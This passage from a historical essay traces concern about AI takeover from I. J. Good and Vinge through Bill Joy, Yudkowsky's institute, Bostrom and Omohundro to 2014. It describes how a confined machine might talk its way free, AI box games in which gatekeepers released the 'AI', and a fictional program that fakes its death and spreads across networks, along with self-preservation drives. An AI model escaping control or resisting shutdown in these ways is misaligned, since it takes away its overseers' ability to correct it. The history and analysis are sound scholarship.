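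The early steps in this story look like sensible management, and the machine needs no force until the end. Unlike Wiener's operator, who fails to use the off switch because the machine is too fast for him, Good's operators have plenty of time, but the machine has picked them. Good assumes that the machine wants to stay on. He also assumes that people follow the machine's advice, which is easier to accept, since few would pay for an ultraintelligent machine and then ignore it. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

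Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, also proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped that by 1980 "the implications and the safeguards will have been thoroughly discussed". The deadline fits his forecasts, which Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a study of past AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
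|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

If the machine could arrive as early as 1984, finishing the discussion by 1980 would leave four years to spare.

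Nobody seems to have founded the association. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which traces new ideas about the danger up to 1993, mentions no such body, and the first organisation devoted to the subject dates from 2000. Good himself was an unlikely organiser because he had too many other interests. According to an archive blog at Virginia Tech, where he taught from 1967, his 1979 interview with the magazine Omni covered precognition, climate control and extraterrestrials before it settled on intelligent machines. In 1982 he suggested nearly the opposite of discussing the safeguards in advance. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to solve the problems that an ethical machine might raise, so perhaps people should build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve them.

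### Colossus, HAL and Skynet

Novelists and film-makers did far more with the idea than researchers did. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to develop superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself enough to take control of the planet. The title character of Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is a program that spreads by breaking into computers. It makes itself more intelligent, tries to protect itself and gather resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret before turning on people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* treats the novel as an early source for two ideas that scholars developed decades later: that machines with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, and that a machine might behave well only while it was too weak to do otherwise.

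The most famous of these machines is HAL 9000, the murderous spaceship computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Two of the few scientists who had written about losing control of machines helped to create it. Good was a consultant to Kubrick. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* reports that the film-makers also hired Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to get the details right. Clarke's novel of the same name credits Minsky and Good with discovering, in the 1980s, how to grow neural networks automatically.

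In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet turns on the whole human race, not just the crew of one ship as HAL does. *AI Risk & Opportunity* omits the film because its author was collecting new ideas and couldn't think of any that it had introduced. A reader replied that the film is what most people think of when AI risk comes up. The reader had a point about the film's reach, since Fast and Horvitz were still using Skynet as an example more than thirty years later.

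This kind of fame may have made the subject harder for scientists to raise. Even in 1965, Good felt he had to insist that his remarks were "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that his field had always been on the border of respectability and therefore "on the border of crackpottery". Researchers who already had that reputation had little to gain by predicting that machines would take over.

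### What researchers said in passing

A few of them mentioned the danger anyway. Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Clarke quotes a later passage in which Minsky left open whether people could keep some sort of control over such machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke remarked that few if any studies of the social impact of computers had addressed this. But he was fairly cheerful about it himself, and expected people and machines to coexist for centuries, with people in roughly the position of the Amish in Pennsylvania.

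The most alarming quotation from these years is probably unreliable. In Life magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself to genius level within months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied having said this. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot barely able to get down a straight corridor could travel about the moon for months.

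Other remarks were scattered and gave researchers little to work on. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. In the 1980s Ray Solomonoff, one of AI's founders, and the mathematician Jack Schwartz speculated about social changes that could overwhelm humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but argued for building them quickly. He reasoned that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would arrive sooner or later, and that only a fast-growing, capable culture stood a chance of surviving it.

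Disbelief in intelligent machines doesn't fully explain the silence. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, in which 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. So a majority expected such machines within 50 years. But Muehlhauser knows of no further expert survey on the question until 2005, and the collection of forecasts he examined has only three from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec.

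### The first boom and the disputed winter

Garvey's history of AI in the United States helps explain why experts stopped talking about machines with human abilities. He describes two booms, both of which ended badly. Early in the first, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". They impressed the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's new research funder, which began giving the AI pioneers unprecedented support.

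Moravec recalled that researchers had delivered far less than they had promised but felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. In the early 1970s ARPA lost patience and cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. Researchers learned to be careful about predicting general machine intelligence, which left them badly placed to warn about it.

Neural networks, from which Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to come, had a separate setback. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple versions had serious limits. Funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing, around the time Good proposed his association.

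Historians disagree about how severe this first AI winter was. It is usually blamed on ARPA's cuts and the Lighthill report of 1973, after which the British government withdrew most of its support for AI research. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the cuts mainly hurt a few famous laboratories, whose staff later wrote the memoirs of the period. Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify taking money away from one laboratory, in Edinburgh. In 1973 the US Congress barred ARPA from funding any research without a direct military use, which affected much more than AI. Meanwhile SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978.

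Joining a society takes little commitment, so these numbers may reflect curiosity more than research. They still rule out the idea that the lull happened because too few people were interested in AI to take up Good's proposal. SIGART had nearly three times as many members in 1978 as in 1973, and they don't seem to have started anything like what he proposed.

### The Fifth Generation scare

The 1980s provide a better test. If concern about takeover simply followed AI's money and headlines, it should have surged when they returned.

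They returned with expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists to one narrow job. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, was the leading advocate of expert systems. Funders no longer believed AI researchers' promises, so, in Garvey's account, Feigenbaum warned them of a threat instead.

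The threat was Japan, whose car and electronics exports already worried American leaders. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million programme to develop new computers and AI software. In a keynote speech at the launch conference in Tokyo, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming more important than material resources. They wrote that Japan had to dominate the knowledge industry because it had few natural resources, and that the United States could end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Garvey considers this threat empty because the project concentrated on basic research and had no plans for commercial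 products.

It was very effective at raising money. Thirteen American corporations formed a research consortium, and the Pentagon began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was to spend $1 billion over a decade. Britain followed with the $500 million Alvey programme, and the European programme ESPRIT had $1.5 billion for five years. Commercial AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

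No comparable surge of concern about takeover came with it, partly because Feigenbaum had told Americans to fear that another country might get the machines first. Expert systems also gave people little reason to fear the machines themselves. Wiener's argument depended on machines that learn and Good's on machines that design better machines, and a typical expert system did neither. A 1984 Fortune article quoted by Muehlhauser said that these systems showed fewer signs of intelligence, such as the ability to learn, than code-breaking programs from the Second World War. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about useful narrow software rather than human-level intelligence.

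Researchers who remembered the 1960s also tried to keep expectations down. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior scientists warned that the new enthusiasm could end in disaster, as it had by the late 1980s. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote, with some relish, that companies had bought and used the promised expert systems, and that reality had begun "to assert itself". One person at a Strategic Computing conference said "We've got the money" and counted that as success.

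The episode is good evidence that funding and publicity for AI don't by themselves produce alarm about takeover, but it can't show what would have happened if the same billions had gone into machines that learn.

### What the critics organised around

AI had prominent critics throughout these years, but few worried about a takeover. Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and again in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that AI's methods would not lead to human intelligence. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find the report weak, judged it largely correct and noticed that AI researchers had hardly answered it. People Dreyfus convinced had less reason to fear takeover, since a machine that can't match human thought is unlikely to seize power. But when Dreyfus wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", he often meant a computer programmed by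 the methods of the 1960s, so his argument did not rule out the neural networks that Good had in mind.

The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum came closer to the subject. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that people took it seriously. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not hand certain roles, such as a judge's, to computers, however well they might perform them. This is an objection to gradual takeover. But Weizenbaum did not expect machines to become more intelligent than people and escape, and he had little patience with those who promised great things from AI. When he reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in 1983, he pointed out that Simon and Newell had made nearly identical claims a quarter century earlier.

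The critics who did build an organisation were mainly worried about nuclear war. Computer scientists in California started Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the early 1980s. They campaigned against relying on computers to control nuclear weapons, and against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Wiener had also used nuclear war as his main example, but he imagined a machine that played the war game too well, by the wrong rules, while the campaigners expected complicated software to break down. Their fear was easier to organise around than Good's machine, which did not exist and which he had wanted people to build. Programmers knew from their own work that software fails, and the missile shield was a real programme whose budget Congress could cut.

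Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, and he sent in a short third-person biography. In it he recalled the opening of his 1965 paper, about the survival of man, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant after Good died.

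## Vinge, Bill Joy and the first institutes, 1993-2013

Good's argument found new readers in 1993, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took it up at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail once something smarter than people was driving progress. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) traced the idea to an opinion piece he had published in Omni in January 1983.

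Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

### Why Vinge thought confinement would fail

Vinge did not expect laws to prevent the Singularity. He argued that even if every government were in deadly fear of it, a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages.

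The engineer Eric Drexler, known for promoting nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom, agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they were a threat. He had suggested confining them physically, or building rules into them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being the machine. You are locked in your house with limited access to outside data, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Over a few years of your time, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

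At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's time lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. If they meet for an hour to discuss its latest suggestion, it has more than a century to prepare the next one. But the masters decide what the prisoner may read and how often it may speak, and they could run it more slowly. Vinge also doubted that a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. His argument about advice is stronger than his argument about speed. A superhuman machine would be safe if everyone ignored its advice, but nobody would pay to build it for that. People would build it to use what it produces, and if they act on plans they can't fully check, they are no longer confining it.

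Vinge objected to built-in rules on economic grounds. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. Whether he was right depends on how much the rules reduce a machine's ability. If the safe machine is nearly as good, many buyers will prefer it because it follows instructions.

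Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines thought computer hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. But a minority suspected that single nerve cells do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the time might have been ten billion times too weak.

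Vinge recommended putting more effort into "intelligence amplification", meaning computers and networks that make people cleverer. He suggested, for example, letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He did not want AI research to lose any funding. Readers who believed him had little to campaign for, because he had argued that neither banning the technology nor confining the machines would work.

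Many of the people who took Vinge seriously were on a mailing list for Extropians, technology enthusiasts who hoped to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught young writer Eliezer Yudkowsky all posted there in the 1990s, years before they became known for their arguments about AI. Most Extropians looked forward to the Singularity. When the famous programmer Bill Joy attacked the idea in March 2000, Fehlinger (2000), in *Bill Joy*, asked the list whether Joy was its enemy.

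### Joy's essay in Wired

Bill Joy, a programmer who was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. He gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most described how people might let machines make more and more of their decisions because the machines decided better. Eventually nobody would understand the decisions, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy learned only after reading the passage that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's.

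This is a clear statement of gradual takeover, and Joy admitted that he saw some merit in it. But in *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued mainly that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology pose a danger that earlier weapons didn't, because they can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas anyone with the right knowledge might be able to use the new technologies. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030.

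The claim about copying is most convincing for engineered viruses, since viruses already copy themselves, and much less convincing for robots. Joy thought it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species, but a robot would need metals, microchips and electricity to reproduce, and therefore most of an industrial economy. He also played down the copying that computers do easily, writing that a program spreading through a network was a nuisance that could at worst disable the network. That is true of a stupid program, but an intelligent one could escape control far more easily by moving to other computers than by building robots, as the novel *The Adolescence of P-1* had suggested in 1977.

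Much of Joy's essay is also about dangers other than machine takeover. His main worry about genetic engineering was that someone might release a plague, by accident or on purpose, and he wrote of the "empowerment of extreme individuals".

Joy considered a few ways to avoid these dangers. Moving to other planets would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines, a sort of immune system for the living world, but Joy feared it might attack the living world itself. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

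Joy knew that checking compliance would be hard. Nuclear tests leave radioactivity that inspectors can measure, and the bomb's makers worked in national laboratories. But companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to examine businesses on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath. He had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up these issues through its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957.

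### The press and the replies

Newspapers covered the essay before it went on sale. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, reported on it first, in the Washington Post on 12 March, and Markoff (2000) followed in the New York Times the next day. Both reporters stressed Joy's background. Markoff noted that such warnings usually came from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream, but Joy had written much of the software that the industry ran on. CNN interviewed Joy, and the presenter on Good Morning America said that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Virginia Postrel wrote in Reason, in *Joy, to the World*, that the comparison came from Joy himself, in his interview with Garreau.

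Ordinary readers liked the essay better than Joy's colleagues did. A report that scot (2000) forwarded to another mailing list, Nettime, described immediate media attention and scepticism in Silicon Valley. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them. But Wired printed responses from 85 readers in July, and *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a disappointed message to the Extropian list, reported that most were generally favourable. Wired selected the letters, so they may not represent its readers as a whole, but they suggest that Joy had plenty of sympathisers who could have been organised.

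Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists had expected nuclear apocalypse. Both groups, they argued, overlooked the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that greatly slowed the development of nuclear power. Consumers and Third World protesters were already slowing genetically modified crops in the same way. Brown and Duguid thought Joy's warning, like those of Malthus and H. G. Wells, would help to prevent what he predicted.

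This argument partly supports Joy, because society can respond to a danger only if somebody raises the alarm. It also assumes that people have time to respond. Society survived the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which turned the public against nuclear power, whereas Joy feared a first accident that nobody could contain.

Brown and Duguid argued that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's language or common sense. These claims were a reasonable description of the robots of 2000, but they have not held up. Even at the time, they implied only that the danger was some way off, which was consistent with Joy's own estimate of thirty years.

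Postrel opposed the proposed ban. If anyone could build these technologies with knowledge alone, she argued, enforcing it would mean watching every garage and basement on the planet, among six billion potential developers. She added that countries such as China and India would want the material benefits anyway. She thought it wiser to learn as much as possible and prepare many defences, and pointed out that the United States kept vaccinating its troops after it gave up biological weapons.

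Her objection follows from Joy's own premise, since the easier a technology is to build, the more useful a ban would be, but the harder it would be to enforce. The objection applies better to viruses than to AI, because the most capable AI systems have turned out to need huge data centres, which are much easier to find than a basement laboratory.

Kurzweil and Vinge took a middle position in their letters to Wired. Kurzweil thought that abandoning broad areas of technology would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise, but he accepted giving up narrower areas to gain time to build defences. Vinge liked this idea, and added that any relinquishment was probably bad if enforcing it required technology that someone had kept.

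### What Joy's warning had produced by 2005

In August 2001, the Foresight Institute's *Issues raised by Bill Joy still being debated* (2001) pointed readers to a new set of commentaries. Drexler had started the institute to prepare society for nanotechnology, and it was interested mainly in that part of Joy's argument, as was nearly everyone else who kept up the debate.

In *Too Little, Too Late?* (2005), Bennett and Sarewitz, two science-policy researchers at Arizona State University, reported that mentions of "nanotechnology" in a large database of popular print media rose from 183 in 1999 to 423 in 2000, and passed 1,750 in 2003. They give Joy perhaps as much credit for this rise as they give the government's new National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000 with $270 million. That is a judgement, because the essay and the programme came out within months of each other and the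 counts can't separate their effects.

Supporters of the programme disliked the attention. Some argued that tiny self-copying robots were impossible, and others that nobody could stop the research. Their criticism kept Joy's scenario out of most mainstream discussions of nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz speculate that the scientists' real objection was to Joy's conclusion. If self-copying machines were possible, there would be a strong case for giving up some research, which most scientists found unthinkable.

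Congress responded in April 2003 with a House Committee on Science hearing, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), whose witnesses included the president of the Foresight Institute and Kurzweil. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), Kurzweil told the committee that there was a moral imperative to continue the pursuit of knowledge. The resulting law, dated 3 December 2003 in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 101*), required the nanotechnology programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

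So an American statute mentioned superhuman AI eleven years before Hawking's warning. But support for the clause was narrow. Bennett and Sarewitz attribute it to the concerns of a single member of Congress, and the bill's sponsors needed everyone's consent to pass it. Most of the law was about speeding up nanotechnology. The National Science Foundation had spent about $10 million on the social implications of nanotechnology over four years, less than 0.4% of government spending on the programme. In August 2004 it invited universities to compete for a new centre on the subject, worth about $2.6 million a year for five years. AI was one of many topics the centre might study.

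Joy had not built anything to carry on the argument. Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, interviewed him for Wired soon after he left Sun. Joy had written two book manuscripts and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of September 2001. The second offered remedies that didn't satisfy him. He had listed some suggestions in the Washington Post shortly after the essay, and he wished more people had noticed. He also said the essay would have been less striking if it had proposed solutions. He was probably right, but the lack of proposals left his sympathisers with nothing to join.

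In January 2005 Joy became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. A year later, in response to his fears about plague, the firm raised $200 million to invest in defences against pandemics and biological attack. VentureBeat's *Kleiner Perkins surprises with 200 million pandemic fund* (2006) mentioned his essay and said such a fund was to be expected from a firm with Joy as a partner. According to Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* (2020), several of the companies it backed later worked on Covid-19, but Kleiner Perkins never raised a second pandemic fund.

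### An institute to build a superintelligence

On 27 July 2000, four months after Joy's week of headlines, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two supporters who provided the money. Unlike Joy, who wanted to stop, the founders wanted the machine built soon, as Good had in 1965. The institute's tax filings, as quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

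Yudkowsky gradually came to think that advanced AI was more likely to be disastrous than he had supposed. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, say it isn't clear exactly when the institute stopped trying to speed up advanced AI and started trying to make it safe. Yudkowsky has called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and focused on identifying and managing the risks, but its tax filings kept the old wording through 2006. The filings probably lagged behind the staff's work, since a small charity has little reason to revise such a sentence promptly.

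The institute's founder reversed his view of its central project, but the institute survived, with donors, a small staff and a subject to work on. Joy's cause, by contrast, had depended on his interest alone, and he moved on.

Yudkowsky's first answer was "Friendly AI", which he set out in a long document in June 2001. A Friendly AI is benevolent, and its actions benefit humanity on the whole. In Burden et al.'s account, the machine's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would use its experience to correct its own idea of friendliness. Yudkowsky did not want a fixed list of rules, which Drexler's scheme might have required. His approach avoids Vinge's problem with the locked house, because a machine whose goals match people's has no reason to plan an escape. But it depends on the machine starting with a roughly correct idea of friendliness, because a machine that starts with a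 badly wrong one may also be wrong about which experiences should correct it.

Yudkowsky then asked whose wishes such a machine should follow. He proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning that the machine should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and only where those wishes agree. Wiener had asked for a machine whose purpose was the one people really desire, and Yudkowsky was trying to define that purpose. Burden et al. point out that his proposal leaves much open, such as how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky meant it as a philosophy of design rather than a plan that an engineer could follow.

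He also tested Vinge's claim about confinement informally, in what he called AI box experiments. He played a machine locked in a computer, and another person played the gatekeeper who could let it out. *Timeline of AI safety* lists games in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005, and the gatekeeper released the machine in all three. Yudkowsky won these games without superhuman intelligence, which suggests that a superhuman machine might also persuade people to release it. But he has not published the conversations, he later wrote that he had lost two other games, and his opponents were already interested in the subject. A gatekeeper who knows that it is only a game also has less to lose by releasing the machine.

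### Paperclips, drives and goals

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave the argument its most famous example in a 2003 paper. Someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as it can. The machine doesn't hate anyone, but it works out that it could make more paperclips by turning the whole Earth, people included, into a paperclip factory. It also works out that its owners will try to stop it, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it acts first to prevent this.

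Bostrom argued that telling the machine to make a million paperclips and then stop would not remove the danger, because it could never be completely sure that it had made a million. If one count left a 1% doubt, and each further count cut the doubt by nine-tenths, the doubt would fall to 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on, but never to zero. A machine whose only goal was to maximize the chance that it had succeeded would therefore always gain a little more from another count than from stopping, and would turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

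The example depends on the word "only". Most people would stop at 99%, because they get tired and have other things to do. Burden et al. note that people don't obviously act to maximise anything, so a machine could presumably be as intelligent as a person without doing so. They also accept that a programmer might eventually find safe instructions for something as simple as making paperclips, but they worry more about tasks that people care about. A machine told to reduce world hunger could follow its instructions by killing hungry people, and no one can list every such mistake beforehand.

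In a 2008 paper, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any machine that pursues a goal will develop certain "drives", whatever the goal is. Such a machine will try to preserve itself, because it can't achieve its goal if it no longer exists. For similar reasons, it will try to gather resources, improve itself, behave rationally and prevent anyone from changing its goal.

Omohundro's drives filled the gap in Wiener's argument from slavery by explaining where a machine's conflicting wishes might come from. They are "subsidiary intentions" in exactly Samuel's sense, but they are still dangerous. It is harder to say how strong they would be in a real machine. A chess program loses if someone unplugs it, but it has no model of being unplugged and doesn't plan to prevent it. The argument applies to machines that understand their own situation and plan ahead, which did not exist in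 2008.

Many people doubted that such an intelligent machine would care about paperclips. Moravec had written in 1998 that intelligent machines would learn people's skills and share their "goals and values", as children do. Bostrom answered with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On that definition the thesis is fairly easy to accept, since knowing how to get something is different from knowing whether it is worth having. But the thesis shows only that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible, not that engineers are likely to build one. A machine that learns mostly from people might well pick up some of their values.

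The American judge Richard Posner also discussed the danger in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, but he imagined machines that become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species". Bostrom's machines instead keep the goal they were given and pursue it too well. This difference mattered in practice because a rebellion is hard to study before it happens, while a philosopher or mathematician on a modest salary can start work on how to specify a goal. Joy's remedy, by contrast, needed the agreement of governments and whole industries.

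### A university, a blog and two rich donors

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. It studied threats to humanity's future, with advanced AI prominent among them, until it closed in 2024. Its Oxford affiliation gave the subject a respectability that the Singularity Institute, a charity, could not. The 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky, who had no degree, alongside chapters on other dangers.

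Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it extensively, mostly about how people reason badly, and his posts became the starting material for LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The blog was an unusual way to recruit people. It reached far fewer than the millions who might see a newspaper story about killer robots, but it kept them reading for months instead of a day. It also gave critics a place to argue. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated there whether one machine could improve itself so quickly that it outran the rest of the world. This was the step in Good's argument that most needed examining, and they gave it closer attention than most universities had. Hanson thought it more likely that many groups would make progress together and copy from one another.

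Members of a community that forms this way learn the arguments from the same few writers, so LessWrong's readers were never a fair sample of informed opinion on AI.

The Singularity Institute also held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. Stanford University co-operated on the first one, and Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for it. The San Francisco Chronicle called it a coming-out party for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits. *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, as the key funders of these early years.

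They paid for a very small operation. As late as 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. An organisation that small could carry on with a handful of donors and no press coverage, which helped at a time when the press seldom raised the danger. But it depended on those donors. If either man had lost interest, as Joy had, there was no government funding or membership income to make up the difference.

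### What the experts thought

Mainstream AI researchers looked at the question in 2008 and 2009, when their main American society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened the panel that Horvitz co-chaired. Most of its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of machines on a large scale, but they recommended more research on understanding and checking how complex systems behave. In July 2009, nine years after his story on Joy, Markoff wrote a front-page New York Times story about scientists worrying that machines might outsmart people. Its headline gave readers roughly the opposite of most panel members' view.

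The panel's doubts deserve weight because its members knew what the programs of the day could do. They were less able to judge what programs would do decades later, since most of the later progress came from training very large neural networks, a technique that became popular only in 2012.

Philosophers had largely ignored the subject until David Chalmers, well known for his work on consciousness, published a long paper on it in 2010. He had spoken at the Singularity Summit the year before. Chalmers broke Good's argument into steps that critics could dispute separately, and listed what might interrupt the explosion, including disasters and a deliberate decision to stop. He also returned to confinement, and suggested running the first such machines inside a simulated world. He concluded, much like Vinge, that a simulated world could not be both useful and perfectly sealed, because observing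 it would let information out.

The British astronomer Martin Rees had been more sceptical. In *Our Final Century* (2003), a book about threats to civilisation, he put Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect to rise to heaven. Yet in 2012 Rees, by then a former president of the Royal Society, joined Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price in founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. He could support its work on AI without accepting the Singularity, because the centre also covered engineered diseases and other dangers that had long worried him.

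The Singularity Institute was also moving away from Vinge's word "singularity". In December 2012 it sold its name, its web address and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a California training company with a much more optimistic view of the future. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the following month.

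## The peak of 2014-2015

By 2014 neural networks had made programs much better at recognising speech and images, and large companies were competing to own the technology. In January Google bought DeepMind, a London company trying to build general machine intelligence, and set up an AI ethics board at the same time. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, two of DeepMind's founders, along with Thiel and Tallinn, are believed to have influenced this. The donors who had kept the Singularity Institute running now knew people inside one of the world's richest companies.

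That spring Hawking wrote a short article with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A blog post, *We should take Skynet seriously*, quoted an early version on 22 April. The Independent published the article on 1 May as *Stephen Hawking* (2014), naming only Hawking in the headline. The four repeated Good's argument about machines that keep improving their own design, and used Vinge's name for the result, the "singularity". They compared the arrival of superhuman machines to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply "call us when you get here", yet the article named only four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the machines' arrival.

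Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were advisers to one of those four institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to a notice on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty (Moss, 2014). Tegmark was also starting another, the Future of Life Institute in Boston, with Tallinn and others. The complaint was fair, but given these ties, the article was also partly an appeal for support.

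### What Bostrom's book added

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer and became a New York Times bestseller, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge. Many of its ideas were already in print, including Good's intelligence explosion, Omohundro's AI drives and Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. But Brundage (2015) pointed out in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that readers had previously had to piece the subject together from conference papers, mixed collections of essays and journalists' books. Bostrom organized this material in one book. He also spent much of it on ways to control a superintelligence, such as building an "oracle" that only answers questions, and found that most of the obvious ones were dangerous.

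He gave the weakest step in Good's argument a form that people could dispute in detail:

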